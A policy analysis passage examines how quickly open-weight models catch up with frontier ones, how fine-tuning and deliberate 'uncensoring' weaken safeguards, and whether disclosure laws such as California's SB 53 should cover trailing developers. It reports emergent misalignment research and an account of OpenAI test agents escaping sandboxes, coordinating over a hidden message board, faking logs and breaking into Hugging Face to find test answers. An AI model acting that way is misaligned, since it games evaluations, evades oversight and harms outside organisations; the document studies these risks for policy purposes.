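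To estimate the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and looked for the most recent day when the leading model of the time was not significantly better than it. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated the index. An open-weight model counted as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This standard is generous, because a model that is probably a little worse can still meet it.

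The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open-weight models have not been catching up on this index.

The true lag could be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers concentrate on the public tests, and frontier labs don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's method also counts from the last day an older model led, which gives a smaller number than counting from the day a leader first reached a score. For instance, Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's score in April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5 came out.

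Chinese models trail American ones by longer than open models trail closed ones. Since 2023, the gap between Chinese and American models has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14, according to Epoch AI.

Ability in dangerous subjects is more relevant to safety than overall ability, and cyberattacks are the best measured of these subjects. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which spanned four levels of difficulty, and also tested them on simulated company networks. CAISI ran its own tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the Epoch index restricted to cyber skills.

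| Open-weight model | Test | Level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, cyber index | The closed frontier at the time | 6–7 months |

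In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, open-weight models trailed the frontier by six to ten months, so they seem to have narrowed the gap in cyber skills. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It gives less weight to the network results, which come from a few simulations without active defenders.

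The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI's cost per task was $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28.

All of these models need far more memory than a home computer has. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated a separate lag for models that can run on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The card has about 29.8 gibibytes of memory. The model's working data takes up 6.6 and other software about 2, leaving 21.2 for the weights, enough for roughly 40 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each.

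Epoch AI then drew one trend line through the best models that would fit on such a card and another through the best models of any size, and measured the average lag between them. The lag was 6.3 to 7.4 months on three measures based on exams and similar tests, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI calculated 90% intervals for the slopes of the lines but reported the lags only as averages, so the range from 6.3 to 12.4 months is the best available guide to the error. Developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the longer lag may be closer to what users experience.

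This estimate is more than a year old, and models now often reason at length before they answer, which needs more working memory. If working memory takes up 15 gibibytes, the same card has room for only about 25 billion parameters. Even so, someone with a good gaming computer probably waits about a year for abilities that once needed a data centre, and anyone willing to rent hardware can get them sooner.

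### The adaptation buffer

These measurements support the premise that dangerous capabilities reach trailing developers. But they don't show that disclosure rules should target those developers, because a frontier lab that gets a capability several months earlier can warn everyone else about it.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She writes that governments can track how close AI is to overtaking people by watching a few very expensive systems at the frontier. But that isn't enough if they worry about a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, because that capability becomes cheaper and spreads.

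Toner argues that governments can't keep such a capability scarce for long without becoming very intrusive. She imagines a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. She would prefer to use the buffer to build defences. For cyberattacks, her suggestions include training the operators of critical infrastructure, putting the latest AI into defensive software and planning for recovery. For biological weapons, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, working on vaccines, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring disease. She calls these only sketches, since she isn't an expert in either field.

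A lag of four to seven months gives a software company time to fix a flaw, but probably not enough time for anyone to develop a universal flu vaccine. Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent serious damage.

However, in Toner's account the buffer can start before a leader releases its model, once people can clearly foresee the capability, so better forecasting makes it longer. Suppose a lab's tests show six months before a release that its next model will be able to do something dangerous, and open-weight models follow four months after the release. Defenders then have ten months to prepare if the lab shares its results at once, and only four if it waits until release. A shorter lag means that a larger share of the preparation time comes before release, when only the frontier lab has the evidence. A law such as SB 53 makes poor use of this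 time because it lets a company wait until release day to publish its report on a model.

The other way to lengthen the buffer is to delay the spread of the capability. Both methods were tried in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access to trusted defenders instead of releasing it widely, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

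Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls. Selected security partners got earlier access. So at least one trailing developer has voluntarily lengthened the buffer, though only by about a tenth.

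Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and they present GLM-5.3 as the arrival of the capability Anthropic had warned about. They found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Barry's estimate suggests a slightly longer buffer. If the six to seven months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model was at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. In either case, defenders had months to prepare, and they could use that time because a frontier lab had told them what was coming.

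### When the leaders' warnings fall short

Leading developers may not reach every dangerous capability first. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, which was better than Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios. This is only one benchmark, and GLM-5.3 trailed on the broader cyber index, but it shows that a company can be behind overall and ahead in a speciality. Toner also raises the possibility that someone will discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

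Defenders also can't learn from a frontier lab's disclosures when the buffer will end, because only the trailing developer knows when it will release its weights and what safeguards it has added. This is a reasonable argument for asking trailing developers that train strong open-weight models to give notice, as Z.ai did. It is a weaker argument for making them publish full test results, because once the weights are public, AISI, CAISI or anyone else with the hardware can test the model. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model that a lab hasn't released.

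This reasoning does not apply to a startup that fine-tunes GLM-5.3 to answer customers' emails. The capability became public when Z.ai released the weights, so a disclosure from the startup would add nothing to the warning. A disclosure might be useful if the startup had made the model more dangerous, for example by training it further on cyberattacks.

### Dangers that outlast the buffer

Some dangers shrink a great deal once defences catch up. If defenders have used a strong model to find and fix a program's flaws, an attacker who gets an equally strong model six months later should find fewer. Toner thinks newer models can partly protect against older ones in some cases. But programmers keep writing new code with new flaws, so defenders have to keep searching.

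Defenders also have to get fixes to users quickly, because a published fix can help attackers find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the original flaw from each fix and built attacks that worked on six recent versions of the browser. A victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read their files and steal saved passwords. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

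Organisations that change slowly stay exposed for longer. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders too, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. A critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, pointing out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) uses "resilience" to mean the capacity to adapt, and a hospital with old equipment and a small IT department has little of it. Delangue is probably right about technology companies, but the buffer helps hospitals much less.

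Biological weapons are probably the most persistent danger. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. The human body can't be updated like software, and vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring need continuing work. Improving these would reduce the danger, but a model released now could still help an attacker years later.

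Toner excludes one danger from her argument, the loss of control over AI systems more capable than people. Societies have no experience of adapting to machines smarter than people, as they have with tools that criminals misuse. This danger also depends on frontier systems, so it gives little reason to move disclosure duties from frontier labs to trailing developers.

For the dangers that persist, rules on trailing developers remain relevant long after the leaders' warnings, but they become harder to apply as the capability gets cheaper. If the price of an attack like the one on Firefox fell 13-fold a year, it would drop from $1,000 to about $6 in two years. A column in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to work on cybersecurity instead. Disclosure is a more modest aim, but a regulator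 would still have to find everyone who offers the capability. Screening orders for synthetic DNA avoids this problem because it works the same way whichever model the customer used.

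## What happens to safeguards when a model is modified

A startup that adapts another company's model can rely on the original safeguards only if they still work after the changes. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless, and people have published thousands of models with the refusals deliberately removed.

### Two ways to raise risk

Williams and colleagues point out that a downstream developer can make a model riskier by adding capability or weakening safeguards, either of which can happen by accident.

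| | On purpose | By accident |
|---|---|---|
| Adding capability | A criminal trains a model to break into networks | A security firm trains a model to find flaws so that it can fix them, and attackers use the same skill |
| Weakening safeguards | A hobbyist removes a model's refusals | A shop fine-tunes a model on customer emails, and it starts answering requests it used to refuse |

Making a model more capable can take few resources. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others of improvements such as teaching a model to use a search engine or having it choose the best of several answers. The researchers expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit. Most had gains above 5, and many exceeded 20.

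Suppose a model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, half of California's threshold. A modification with a gain of 20 would make it perform, on the relevant task, like a model trained with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold. The modification itself would add hardly any computation. The example probably exaggerates what a startup can do today, because leading developers now build many of these techniques into their models before release. The gains also apply only to particular benchmarks.

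### How harmless training weakens refusals

A model learns what to refuse only after pre-training, so it usually still has the knowledge needed to answer a request it refuses. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites one explanation for why refusals are fragile, which is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. A model fine-tuned to begin every answer helpfully may then complete a request it would once have refused.

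In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless, widely used datasets could weaken its safeguards. This was true of both open models and models available only through a company's online service. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which 100 harmless examples were enough to severely damage the safeguards. Screening the data for toxic content doesn't prevent this, because the data contains none.

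Models that process sound have the same weakness. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes fine-tuning three such models using four harmless datasets. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from under 10% to as much as 87%. The researchers had filtered the data by its proximity, apparently to harmful examples, so an ordinary business dataset would probably do less damage.

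Han and Takahashi, who work at a Japanese government research institute, tested models that other people had already fine-tuned and published, which are closer to what a customer might download. They ran 15 public benchmarks, with 12,538 prompts in all, and compared each model with the original developer's chat version. The table shows the results for six models that people had built for ordinary purposes from Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B. Negative numbers mean the modified model was less safe.

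| Purpose of the fine-tuning | Harmful requests (points) | Cyberattack requests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, using a content-safety dataset | −14.2 | −29.9 |
| Calling software functions | −5.7 | +4.3 |
| Writing code | −3.1 | −2.1 |
| Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 |
| Generating requests to other software | −1.1 | −4.9 |
| Following instructions with step-by-step reasoning | +6.2 | +11.6 |

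On average, these six models lost 3.3 points on harmful requests and 0.8 on cyberattacks, but one became much less safe and another became safer. The largest loss was in a model fine-tuned on a dataset about content safety, so a modifier can't judge the effect from the subject of the data. The four models based on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B had no average loss on harmful requests.

The benchmarks probably miss some of the damage to safeguards. Another Llama model, whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals, lost only 1.9 points on harmful requests. Han and Takahashi started every conversation with an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which a user running a downloaded model can leave out. The models they tested are also tiny by current standards.

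Accidental losses may be fairly easy to repair. Han and Takahashi made a small patch from the original chat model and applied it to that model's derivatives without further training. On the Llama models, the patch raised safety by 8.5 points on average, more than fine-tuning had lowered it, with few side effects. The side effects were worse on the Qwen models, and the researchers don't claim that the patch would stop someone determined to get around it. A startup that damaged its model's refusals by accident has no reason to get around the patch, but it has to notice the damage before it can apply one.

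A company that keeps its weights private can check for this damage itself. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service on two common datasets, for $17.42 and $37.95. Unlike the open models in the study, the model became less harmful on average, though the estimates varied a lot. OpenAI's logs recorded a safety evaluation during the process, which may explain the difference. However, Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, despite checks on the training data and on the model's inputs and outputs.

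### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The modified model wrote such code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did.

The modified model also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), about 20% of its answers to a selected set of these questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment and found it in several models, including one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen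 models. It remains unclear how the bad behaviour spreads from one task to others.

The effect varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the original model's internal activity on a question, measured before any fine-tuning, helped to predict how well aligned the modified model's answer would be. A modifier with access to the weights might eventually use this to decide what to test. The researchers also tried different training schedules, but none clearly produced a better-behaved model that had learned the narrow task equally well.

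A small firm's main difficulty at present is deciding what to test. A company that fine-tunes a coding assistant will check whether it writes good code, but has little reason to ask it about the future of humanity. Few companies would deliberately train a model on insecure code, though, and the 20% figure doesn't show whether the occasional flaws in ordinary code would have a similar effect.

### Safeguards removed on purpose

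Anyone who wants a capable model without refusals can download one that someone else has already modified. Three counts of these "uncensored" models on Hugging Face differ, partly because they include different things.

| Source | Period | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | 8,608 | Model pages with words such as "uncensored" in the name, tags or description |
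| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 | Original altered models, without 8,164 repackaged copies |
| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models altered by one popular method; about 600 in 2024 |

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is the best guide to the number of different uncensored models because it separates originals from copies, though an AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. The number of originals produced each month rose from about 89 to about 338 after a free tool automated the uncensoring process in November 2025. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the process can now take a few minutes and, according to the head of an AI security company, run on a $400 laptop.

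*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), the best source on downloads, recorded 43.1 million for uncensored models, close to the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The number of people is certainly smaller, because Hugging Face counts a new download each time someone sets up a model on another machine. The total leaves out almost 10% of the models, for which download figures were missing, but it probably includes some whose makers had not removed any safeguards, because the search terms included "roleplay".

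Most of these models come from a few families. In Sokhansanj's data, 4,386 of the models were based on Meta's Llama, but Qwen's share rose from 16.6% to 32.1% after March 2025. 10a Labs traces 57% of its whole collection to Western base models and 38% to Chinese ones, with Qwen making up four-fifths of the Chinese group. Uncensored models also tend to be small. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data is about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card.

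To test whether the alterations worked, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the prompts, and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. Most were plain requests, on subjects such as fraud, disinformation and physical harm. GPT-5 judged the answers, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. The altered models complied with 80.0% of requests on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%, counting partial help as compliance.

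One of the unaltered models, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, complied with 39% of the requests, more than twice the rate of any other unaltered model. One model is weak evidence, but it is a reason to test a distilled model's refusals instead of assuming they match those of the model it started from.

Smaller altered models often complied as readily as larger ones. They aren't necessarily as dangerous, because a weak model may comply but give poor advice. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) finds that the dangerous capability exposed by removing safeguards grows with model size. The same alteration will therefore do more harm as open-weight models improve.

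Uncensored models have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks, according to NPR. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The largest group, 37%, was general-purpose chatbots.

The deliberate removal of safeguards strongly suggests that some downstream developers raise risk, but it does little to support a disclosure rule. Most of the models are openly labeled as uncensored, which is how the researchers found them, so a duty to disclose would add little. Many of the makers are hobbyists who use pseudonyms, and copies stay in circulation after an original disappears. A regulator could easily find some makers, such as Venice.ai, a company that commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and sells access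 to it. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted, so action by the hosting sites might achieve more than rules for each maker.

### Protection that survives modification

An original developer can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, so there is less for anyone to uncover later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data, then training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

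The stricter of the two filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from biology papers, about 8% of the main training set. The other sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which determined whether to keep them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of a test of biological knowledge, and their general abilities didn't noticeably decline.

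The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but the models still resisted after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text. Earlier protections, which developers add after pre-training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid one of the protections added after pre-training. This may be the most useful result for a startup that means no harm, because such fine-tuning can accidentally damage a model's refusals.

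Filtering offers less reassurance against determined attackers. The attack took 17 hours on two high-end chips. If each chip rents for about $4 an hour, that cost about $140, and a serious group could easily spend many times more. Filtering also didn't stop models from answering the biology questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. Adding a second kind of protection helped, but no combination of protections withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

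Later work has weakened the case further. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked the same models with a better method in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. On the questions used for training, the filtered model scored 69.3%, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. On new questions, the filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%. The filtered model had scored only 45.3% under the ordinary attack, so the better method cut the gap from about 15 points to six.

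Rosati and colleagues suggest that, given such attacks, filtering may offer little or no resistance. The scores on new questions are consistent with a small benefit, but each attack was run only three times and the results varied, so the remaining six points could be partly chance.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit in models that work with proteins instead of language. A filtered model was clearly worse than an unfiltered one at predicting laboratory results for viral proteins. Ordinary fine-tuning closed part of the gap, and further training on the withheld data left no measurable gap. The protection from filtering therefore depends partly on how hard it is for an attacker to get the withheld data and pay for the training.

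A developer might do better by suppressing the knowledge during pre-training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined suppression with filtering in a 1-billion-parameter model, using medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Matching an unfiltered model took an attacker over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did with filtering alone. This is promising, but the model was small, and the experience with *Deep Ignorance* is a good reason to wait for other researchers to attack the method.

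All of these protections work better against some dangers than others. A general assistant doesn't need detailed virology, but a coding assistant needs programming knowledge that also helps attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes filtering as more robust than other approaches, but technical protections for open-weight models as still immature.

### Who can reduce the risk, and who can see it

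Only the original developer can filter the training data, even imperfectly, because filtering has to happen before or during pre-training. A business that deploys an open-weight model can add its own controls, as Mistral argued, but it can't remove what the model has already learned. The original developer also decides whether to release the weights, and it can find out beforehand what the model would do if malicious users had it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires testing it after malicious fine-tuning. A developer that tests only the refusals it trained into the model will therefore underestimate the danger.

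According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a company that keeps its weights private can monitor both fine-tuning and ordinary use, and can cut off an attacker.

The original developer cannot foresee what every modification will do. In the results for the six Llama models, the same starting model became safer or less safe depending on the training. When a startup fine-tunes a model and offers it only as an online service, only the startup has the new weights and the training data. Outsiders can test the finished product, but they can't easily tell whether a bad answer comes from the original model or from the fine-tuning. The startup can find out by running the same tests on both versions.

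Anyone who modifies a model after downloading its weights has enough access to test its safeguards. Williams and colleagues suggest that they may be better able to find and fix problems than someone who modifies a model through a company's online service. Public benchmarks cover refusals reasonably well and are cheap to run on a small model. Testing whether a modified model could help someone make a biological weapon is much harder and requires specialists whom few startups employ.

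People who modify a model also get little guidance from its original developer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. About 75% had some safety information, but it was often a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no details about how the developer had tested it or when its safeguards failed. Many developers also didn't say which other models had shaped their own, for instance through distillation. A startup that modifies one of these models may therefore not know which safeguards it has inherited or what might break them.

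Nobody has counted how many modifiers test what they changed. The nearest figures come from Han and Takahashi, who used an AI model to read the descriptions of published derivatives. Of 2,688 derivatives of four small models, 147 (5.5%) documented any safety aim or measure, as did 324 of 3,353 derivatives (9.7%) of the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Some modifiers may test without mentioning it, but the figures could also be too high, because a description could count by stating that its author had removed the refusals. All of these modifiers had the weights, so lack of access can't explain why so few mention safety.

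## Which developers the recorded incidents came from

People have published thousands of models with weakened safeguards, but these support a new disclosure rule only if they lead to serious harm and that harm comes from the developers the rule would cover. The public record is mixed. OpenAI, a frontier lab, was responsible for the best-documented case of AI agents breaking into another company. Smaller and trailing developers made many of the products used to cause a different kind of harm, such as fake sexual images of real people.

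### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account. The company was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text to prove it succeeded. OpenAI left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure its models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer whose only link to the outside was supposed to be an internal service that fetched software packages.

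Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model similar in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its agents began getting around the isolation in May, during training. They left notes for one another in the package service, using it as a kind of message board, and got the service to reach the internet for them. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled the service's outage in early July didn't know what the notes meant. They rebuilt the service, which unintentionally erased the message board, and testing resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

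The agents were trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck rarely gave up, and some began to look for the answers on other companies' systems. On July 10, one of them found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. The next day, agents used stolen access and previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

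Most of the agents already had the flag, but they had read a public version of the test and concluded that the grader would check how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

Over the following days the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets, and it reports no evidence of tampering with the public models. OpenAI (2026) reported in an earlier notice that the agents also got into four accounts on other services. The agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

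Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, with help from its own AI-based monitoring. It shut the agents out, reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public on July 16, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security team received its first alert on July 19, eight days after the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion on July 20, then notified Hugging Face and announced its role on July 21. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the company had no such monitoring on these tests.

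Hugging Face used a trailing developer's model to investigate the attack. It had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried frontier models through their developers' online services. Those services' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company.

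### Why California's law did not apply

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, didn't treat the breach as reportable. Jonathan Snow, its deputy director for homeland security, told legislators on August 10 that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He added that the state had learned of the summer's incidents through voluntary disclosure.

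Snow didn't specify which threshold he meant, and others have given different explanations:

- **The harm was too small.** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.
- **The models were under test.** KQED also reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.
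- **The model or company was too small.** Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed.

Bauer-Kahan then listed the possible thresholds to Snow: computing power, spending, 50 deaths or injuries, and a billion dollars of damage. Snow replied only that his office was still evaluating them. A spokesperson for the office later gave the clearest official explanation, telling Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That explanation concerns the type of incident, not the size of the model or the company, so the most likely reason is that nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

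The other two explanations are weaker. Internal use doesn't automatically exempt a model, because the legal text on Counsel Stack requires the state's reporting form to ask whether an incident involved internal use. The exclusion for evaluations covers only incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and only if the test was designed to provoke deception, whereas ExploitGym was designed to test hacking. Some agents faked parts of their activity logs, so the law's deception provision arguably applied, but the deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The accounts of the breach don't give the research model's training compute, so it could have been below the law's compute threshold.

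If the harm threshold was decisive, extending SB 53 to trailing developers without changing the threshold would not help much, because a startup whose agents did the same thing would also have nothing to report. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced two days after OpenAI's admission, has a similar gap. It would require reports of a short list of events, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and only when they occur outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

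On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major lab to seek changes to the law. The proposal would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, including conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. These changes would address the gap that the breach exposed, but only for frontier models, so a small company running agents on an older open-weight model would still be outside the law.

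In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits of leading developers. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", as KQED quotes him. This is close to the argument for regulating trailing developers. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Concern about smaller models therefore helped defeat a rule for the companies whose agents later caused the first publicly confirmed breaches of this kind.

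### What other frontier labs found

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look through about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru, who manages Anthropic's cyber threats policy, said at the August hearing that these models hadn't broken out of a sandbox. An outside contractor had left an internet connection open, although according to the instructions there wasn't one. The organisations had names very similar to those of the test's invented targets, and the models got in with basic techniques. Guru said no customer data was affected.

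One of the models involved was not a frontier model, so an agent may not need the latest capabilities to break into a poorly protected company. Guru mentioned this when a legislator asked about SB 53's thresholds, and raised the question of whether they should be lower. This is probably the best evidence from these incidents for covering less capable models, although a frontier lab was using the model.

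Meta disclosed unauthorised access by its systems at about the same time. More cases involving OpenAI emerged later. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, according to Mission Local. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

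The total number of such incidents is unknown. California sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI officials told the Attorney General's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. No court has ruled on either allegation yet. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

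The independent report was also limited in scope. The research groups METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behaviour from June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning signs in May. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can restrict what outside investigators examine.

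### Harms from smaller and trailing developers

None of the frontier labs' break-ins is known to have injured anyone. The harms associated with smaller and trailing developers are more personal and have affected far more people.

Fake sexual images are the clearest example of harm from modified open models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable image models adapted to imitate particular people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the models targeted women. Many of the models' descriptions indicated that they were meant for making sexual images without consent. Adapting a model could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. The makers had started from open models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, so they were downstream developers, and many were probably individuals with no staff.

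People can also make such images without running a model themselves, by using "nudify" websites that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of these sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Chiu's office illustrated the harm with a case at a Californian middle school, where fake nudes of 16 pupils had circulated. One operator, Briver, settled in 2025 for $100,000 and agreed to stop. These sites seldom reveal which model they use, so the Oxford researchers' count shows the connection with open models more clearly than the lawsuit does.

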